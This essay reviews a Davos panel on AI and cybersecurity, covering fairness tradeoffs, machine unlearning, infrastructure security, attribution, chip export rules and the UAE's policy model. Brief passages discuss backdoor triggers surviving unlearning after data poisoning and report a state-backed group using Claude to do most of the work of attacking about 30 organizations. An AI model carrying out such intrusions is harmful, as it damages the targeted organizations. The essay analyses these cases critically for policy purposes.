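Alkhzaimi asks for AI without bias, which may not be possible. At Davos she spoke of building algorithms so that their "DNA" removes bias, and in Dubai she said the default should be "diverse, not biased". More varied output is a reasonable fix for a picture generator that draws every beautiful woman as blonde, an example an artist in the Dubai audience raised. Bias is harder to fix in decisions about people. For example, a hypothetical fraud detector checks 1,000 customers in each of two groups, one with 500 fraudsters and the other with 200. In both groups it catches 80% of the fraudsters, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 honest customers in the first group, or 20%, and 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5%. Unless the detector is perfect, it can't equalize all three rates while the groups differ in how much fraud they contain,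 so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

Her position on artists is more modest. Fung compared generative AI to a student copying old masters. Alkhzaimi rejected the comparison and said developers should not use artists' work without "giving them actual recognition". She is asking for credit, which is less than consent or payment, and even credit is difficult to give when one picture draws a little on millions of others.

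### Erasing a person's traces

At Davos, Alkhzaimi said lawmakers can write a right to be forgotten into regulation, "but it doesn't mean anything if the technology is not catching up". Her example, in the Digital Watch transcript, is that no algorithm can erase a person's footprint from the internet. This is literally true, and even much better technology wouldn't change it, because no algorithm can reach copies on private machines. But European law doesn't require total erasure. It lets people demand that a particular organization delete their data, or that a search engine stop listing a page under their name. These rights are worth having, even though they have exceptions.

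Her point is stronger for trained AI models, which she didn't mention, because they don't store their training data in rows that a company can delete, the way a database does. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model, so that it behaves like a model trained only on the remaining data.

Retraining from scratch achieves this exactly but takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed an exact method that takes less. A developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by majority vote. To forget one record, the developer retrains only the model whose data included it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The small models tend to be less accurate, and companies don't normally build large language models this way.

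For language models, researchers mostly use approximate unlearning methods, which train the finished model a little further until it does badly on the unwanted text but still does well on the rest. Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can restore much of the unwanted material. By the study's measure, models retained 21% of it on average after unlearning, but 83% once their weights were rounded to four bits each. This happens because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase the change. For example, a weight might move from 0.51 to 0.54, but both round to 0.5 at the nearest tenth.

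Keeping data out of training works better than making a model unlearn it afterward. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on such material, far more than models that had unlearned it. They could still use the information when someone supplied it. Filtering does little for a private person, because the request to be forgotten usually comes after training, and a model with web search can look the person up anyway.

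The same limits apply to recovery from data poisoning. A company that discovers 250 poisoned documents may want the model to unlearn them, but if unlearning only suppresses the trigger, going back to an earlier clean copy is probably safer, provided the company kept one.

### Lee's objection: do the basics first

Lee thought the whole discussion had its priorities wrong. He said in the Digital Watch transcript that many infrastructure companies have no idea what is going on inside their own plants, yet there are serious discussions about preventing AI attacks. He added: "I'm like, could you just go do the basics?" Attackers often don't need a clever flaw because they can misuse the controls, for example by adding chemicals to the water as an operator would. Chaudhry agreed and pointed to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, which began with stolen credentials for remote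 access.

Both men sell security, though not mainly against AI attacks. The Colonial example is a good one. The Forum has since taken the opposite view. In January 2026 Akshay Joshi, who heads its Centre for Cybersecurity, said that AI-enabled vulnerabilities "represent the greatest cyber risk today", according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026). In the survey that ADMIN Magazine reported, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk. These are opinions, and the fastest-growing risk can still be small.

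In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. The group got into only a few of them and relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so hallucination hinders attackers too, at least for now. Basic protection would remove most of the old weaknesses that worried Britain's cyber security centre a year later.

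This makes Lee's advice better than his reason for it. Attackers go after a target when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose a small water company would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 10% chance of working. The expected gain is $2,000, so an attack that costs $10,000 in skilled labor isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the company becomes a target. Basic protection that reduces the chance of success to 1% lowers the expected gain to $200, making the attack unprofitable again. Cheaper AI attacks are therefore a reason to adopt basic protection sooner.

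The basics don't cover everything. The AI discoveries that US agencies disclosed in December 2026 affect cryptography now in use, so a company with perfect passwords and prompt updates could still be exposed. A locked-down network also won't help an operator who installs a poisoned model. But even then, if operators can see what is happening inside their plants, which is Lee's first demand, they have a chance of noticing that the pumps are behaving abnormally.

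## Regulation, technological sovereignty and the UAE as a model

Many companies go without basic protection even though it is often cheap, so governments may have to require it. Alkhzaimi wants them to, but thinks they are much too slow. At Davos in January 2025, according to the Digital Watch transcript, she said attackers can launch an attack "in seconds", while the public and private sectors need years to agree on a law. She wanted regulation that is "a bit fast and agile", and gave the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds as examples.

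### How fast the attacks were

Neither attack happened in seconds. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline first logged in on April 29, 2021, using a stolen password for an old account that had no second login step. Their ransom note appeared on May 7. The company then chose to shut down the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching its control equipment, and took five days to restart it. Alkhzaimi called this a supply-chain attack. It did interrupt the supply of fuel, but the term normally means attacking a victim through one of its suppliers.

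The standard example of that is the attack on SolarWinds, a US software company. Hackers got into its systems in September 2019, and by the following spring they had hidden a back door in an update to Orion, its network management program. SolarWinds signed the update and sent it out as usual, so customers who checked the signature saw nothing wrong. The attack came to light only in December 2020.

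Alkhzaimi said the SolarWinds attack disrupted about 18,000 participants and cost around €10 billion, but she gave no source for the cost. About 18,000 customers downloaded the malicious update, but the hackers went on to exploit very few of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6% of those who downloaded it. In the transcript, she also calls it "the NATO attack", which is either a slip or a transcription error, since the US government blames Russia's foreign intelligence service.

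Comparing the seconds an attack takes with the years a rule takes is misleading, because a rule only has to be in force before the attack. The weakness at Colonial was very old, and a 2015 rule requiring a second login step would probably have stopped that break-in. Regulating quickly matters more when the technology is new.

Governments can also move quickly when they already have the powers. Within a month of the Colonial attack, US regulators ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. They issued a more detailed order in July, but operators complained that it dictated particular measures, and a year later the regulators rewrote it to require results instead. Gobind Singh Deo told the Davos panel that Malaysia had put a cybersecurity bill to parliament in March 2024. It was law by the time he spoke ten months later.

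Jay Chaudhry worried more about too much regulation than about slow regulation. "Over-regulation is always bad," he said, which is true by definition. His firmer claim was that companies don't need to be told much because those that neglect security will fail. Colonial doesn't fit that claim well. Suppose a pipeline company can spend $3 million a year on better protection and remove a 10% yearly chance of a long shutdown. If a shutdown would cost the company $20 million, the protection saves it an average of $2 million a year, less than it costs, so the company has good reason to decline. But if the shutdown would also cost everyone else $200 million, the protection is worth $22 million a year to society. There is a good case for a rule because the people who would lose most don't set the security budget.

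Robert Lee's version of the objection is more useful. He wanted governments to harmonize their rules, and praised Malaysian officials for finding out what had worked in Singapore and the US before drafting their own.

### The EU's AI Act and the problem of attribution

Alkhzaimi called the EU's risk-based rules "amazing" but said their "attribution structures are not very clear". She almost certainly meant the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as social scoring, sets strict rules for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most alone. It has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models. The Act is more specific about attacks on AI than the 2024 white paper, because it requires high-risk systems to have defenses against data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

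She also complained that regulators weigh risks but not values, such as a right "not to be analyzed". The Act partly addresses this by banning most software that reads people's emotions at work or school.

The Act's history supports her point about speed. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text that had barely covered them. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. Her remark in the Geneva interview that standards take three years to write looks about right here, or even too low.

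Attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an attack, is mostly outside the Act's scope. The Act is a product-safety law for companies that build and use AI, and criminals will ignore it. If she meant legal responsibility when an AI system harms someone, her complaint was well timed, because weeks after the panel the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on AI liability.

AI probably does make attribution harder. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain gang carried out an attack. They then find a tool that turns up in 90% of that gang's attacks and 5% of everyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

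0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 82%

If AI helps other groups write similar tools, so that such tools appear in 45% of their attacks, the same discovery raises the chance to only 33%. However, an attacker who uses a company's AI service leaves records there, which allowed Anthropic to investigate the 2025 campaign that used Claude. A law requiring companies to keep such records would help, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

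In both of her examples, investigators named a culprit fairly soon. The FBI identified the gang behind the Colonial attack within three days, and the US government formally blamed Russian intelligence for SolarWinds four months after the discovery. Reaching the culprits was harder. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser who contributed to the white paper, told Reynolds in *'We're continuously under attack'* that he wants more diplomatic and economic pressure on countries that harbor cybercriminals. He also recommends going after the criminals' money. In the Colonial case, the authorities recovered most of the bitcoin the company had paid.

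### Who can buy the chips

At Davos, Alkhzaimi blamed a "chip act" for holding back hardware development outside a few favored regions. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 mainly subsidizes American factories and research, so she more likely meant US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips. Nine days before the panel, the outgoing Biden administration had announced a rule that would have capped sales to most countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and agreed on a technology deal with the UAE the same month.

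The UAE's position has since improved considerably. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a July 10 rule that lets the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a license. By contrast, controls tightened in November for Singapore, the white paper's other model country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule added license requirements for Singapore and four other countries because of the risk that buyers would divert chips.

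| Buyer | Needs a US license for advanced AI chips in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and Core42, two UAE AI companies | No, but they must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or reapply |
| Approved US companies in the UAE, such as Microsoft and OpenAI | No |
| Other UAE companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless the US approves them |
| Buyers in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
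| Buyers in Singapore | Yes, except for qualifying US-headquartered companies |

The UAE is the only country in its new export group that doesn't belong to the international export-control agreements, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, citing reported fears that technology could leak to China and saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family crypto company.

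The November rule also requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This requirement probably applies to G42 as well, because the July approval doesn't override restrictions on how buyers use the chips.

This success is awkward for anyone who hopes to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The UAE gained access partly because, according to the Federal Register, it had advanced US interests during the 2026 war with Iran. Its two approved AI companies must become American companies or apply again. A later US government could presumably reverse all of these decisions.

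### "Just deployment structures"

Alkhzaimi's larger worry is that a few economies will develop AI and treat everyone else as "just deployment structures", places that install what others make. She had made much the same point in October 2024 in The National's *UAE targets long-term cyber resilience in face of hacking threat*, where the reporter paraphrases her as saying that most countries want to reach a technology first and compel others to be users. At Davos she asked for research platforms open to individuals, investment for small firms that monopolies shut out, and room for governments to create their own security tools.

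The World Economic Forum white paper also recommends that countries develop "indigenous" technology suited to local needs, which would reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. It doesn't specify which technologies a country should build itself or how much that would cost.

Cost is the main obstacle. A $1 billion training run costs about $3 a person in a country of 300 million and $100 a person in a country of 10 million. Spain's minister, Óscar López, raised a broader objection at Davos, saying nobody has full sovereignty over AI, not even the US. He thought perhaps three players (the US, China and the EU) could do something about it, and the rest would have to collaborate.

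The record of small states mostly supports López. RSIS (2025), a Singapore think tank, describes small states using AI to gain autonomy and cites the powerful supercomputers in Switzerland and Finland, but both machines run on American-designed chips. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon-40B model in 2023 on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Stargate, a planned five-gigawatt data center complex in Abu Dhabi, involves OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and other foreign companies as well as two Emirati ones, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

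Alkhzaimi did not ask for full independence, however, and partial independence can be worth having. A country that rents a foreign AI model can lose access to it in an afternoon. Chips it has already bought will generally run for years, and nobody can take back a model it has downloaded. A sensible government would therefore list the services it can't do without, estimate how long each would last if the supplier left, and spend its money on those that would fail soonest.

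Emirati companies have begun to talk in roughly these terms. In The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026), "sovereign AI" means keeping sensitive work, such as health care and defense, under domestic law instead of leaving it to foreign cloud providers. Eric Leandri, who runs a company that sells such systems, said only about 30% of the work needs to be handled this way. This definition is narrower than Alkhzaimi's, since a country can have legal control over a data center without being able to build the equipment in it.

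Developing security tools domestically also carries a risk. People trust a cipher because many outsiders have tried and failed to break it, and a national cipher that few foreigners study may hide a weakness like PRINTcipher's. Still, distrust of foreign designs can be reasonable. In 2018, international standards delegates refused to add SIMON to their general list of lightweight ciphers, largely because some of them distrusted its designer, the NSA. The best compromise is probably to develop tools locally and publish them so that anyone can try to break them.

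Small firms may need knowledge more than technological sovereignty. Moschetta and Winslow write in *As cybersecurity risks grow, here are the priorities of executives* that small firms are often the least able to keep up with new threats. Chaudhry said at Davos that basic security is inexpensive and that the real shortage is of understanding. This point seems right and fits Alkhzaimi's request for open research platforms.

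### The UAE as a model

Alkhzaimi cites her own country, the UAE, as a model. "The UAE has much more holistic analysis of technology," she told The National in 2024, adding that it doesn't build technology for a single use. She contrasted this with countries that chase the advantage of being first. In The Innovator, she praised an "open assessment platform" that the UAE was developing with private companies, and said that involving everyone created "collective resilience".

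The contrast with countries that want to be first is doubtful, because the white paper's case study describes a country that wants to lead in nearly everything, and it praises Dubai's virtual assets regulator as one of the first of its kind. The case study lists self-driving vehicles, an AI-powered electricity and water authority, smart cities and quantum research. Most of these are plans or new services, and it gives no results for any of them. It says public bodies and companies can test their systems on a platform run by the Dubai Electronic Security Center, but not how many have done so or what they found. Its source for the center's AI security tool, RZAM, is the center's own page for a browser extension.

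Dubai's plan, one of two with deadlines, aimed to put all government transactions on a blockchain by 2025. A blockchain is a shared record in which each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. When Dubai announced the strategy in 2016, the deadline was 2020, so it had apparently been pushed back five years by the time the white paper cited it. It is unclear whether Dubai met the new deadline. The target is also vague, because an office could count a transaction as "on blockchain" after storing only a fingerprint of it. False entries also become permanent once they are on a blockchain.

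The UAE's target of 100% 5G coverage by 2025 was much easier to meet, because its operators already reported covering well over 90% of the population when the paper appeared. Whether the country reached 100% depends partly on whether coverage is measured by population or by land area, much of which is empty desert.

Singapore's case study is less showy and somewhat more useful. It covers a plan to train specialists and help security companies grow, and a program that guides operators of essential services in managing risks from their suppliers. The SolarWinds attack shows why those risks matter. But the case study reports no results either, and it omits what may be Singapore's best idea, a security label for connected devices that Finland and Germany also recognize. López said Spain had tested hundreds of connected toys and found security holes in half of them, a problem that a label can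 help with.

The white paper concedes that the UAE's model is "not applicable to all countries" but doesn't explain why. Öykü Işık, a business school professor who contributed to it, partly explained this to The National by saying that both countries are small and went digital early. They are also rich and have governments that rarely face serious opposition, which makes it easier to fund a plan and stick to it. The UN's telecommunications agency put the UAE and 45 other countries in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index, which measures laws, institutions and training, not how often attackers succeed.

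UAE policy since then has mostly continued along the same lines. In 2025 the government approved a national cybersecurity strategy based on partnership, governance, protection, innovation and technology building (Feingold, *'AI is a new oil'*, 2025). It also set up an office that uses AI to help draft and review laws, the most direct attempt so far to do what Alkhzaimi asked for. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, which could cut a three-year process to about 11 months. Using a model that invents facts to draft laws is risky, however, as she would presumably agree. For AI itself, the UAE has relied on strategies and guidelines, with nothing as broad as the EU's AI Act.

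Security became a higher priority in the UAE in 2026. *Tech and AI sovereignty in focus* (Combs, 2026) reports that the war with Iran prompted new debate about AI sovereignty. In September, the UAE's cyber chief, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that cybersecurity depends on collective defense (*Cybersecurity is a collective responsibility, says top official*, TradeArabia, 2026), an idea close to Alkhzaimi's "collective resilience". *Beyond AI cyberattacks* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the UAE was also moving toward quantum-resistant security by December.

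### Who wrote the case study, and what it leaves out

Alkhzaimi isn't a neutral judge of the UAE. She has worked on national initiatives there and for sovereign wealth funds, and the Abu Dhabi government funds her university. Bushra AlBlooshi, another contributor to the white paper, was a senior consultant at the Dubai Electronic Security Center, whose tools the case study praises.

The World Economic Forum also has ties to the UAE. It holds council meetings in Dubai and published a 2025 report on emerging technologies with the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body (Dubai Media Office's *WEF and DFF launch Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2025 Report* (2025)). The case study is best read as a description by people close to the program, and nobody independent seems to have checked it. That doesn't make it false, and insiders know things that outsiders don't.

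The case study's largest omission is state surveillance. It mentions privacy once, in a list of ethical issues for regulators to address. Reuters reported in 2019 that former US intelligence operatives working for the UAE had hacked the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. In 2021 three former operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US charges over their work for a UAE company that hacked for the country's government. The UAE has denied separate allegations that it used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware product, against journalists. None of these cases involves Alkhzaimi.

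They do bear on whether other countries should copy the model. Connected cars and smart cities collect a lot of data on where people go, and the UAE's 2021 data protection law exempts government bodies. A system can keep criminals out very well and still give citizens no protection from the agency that runs it. Singapore has had a milder version of this problem. The government said data from its Covid contact-tracing app would be used only to trace contacts, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament limited that use to serious crimes.
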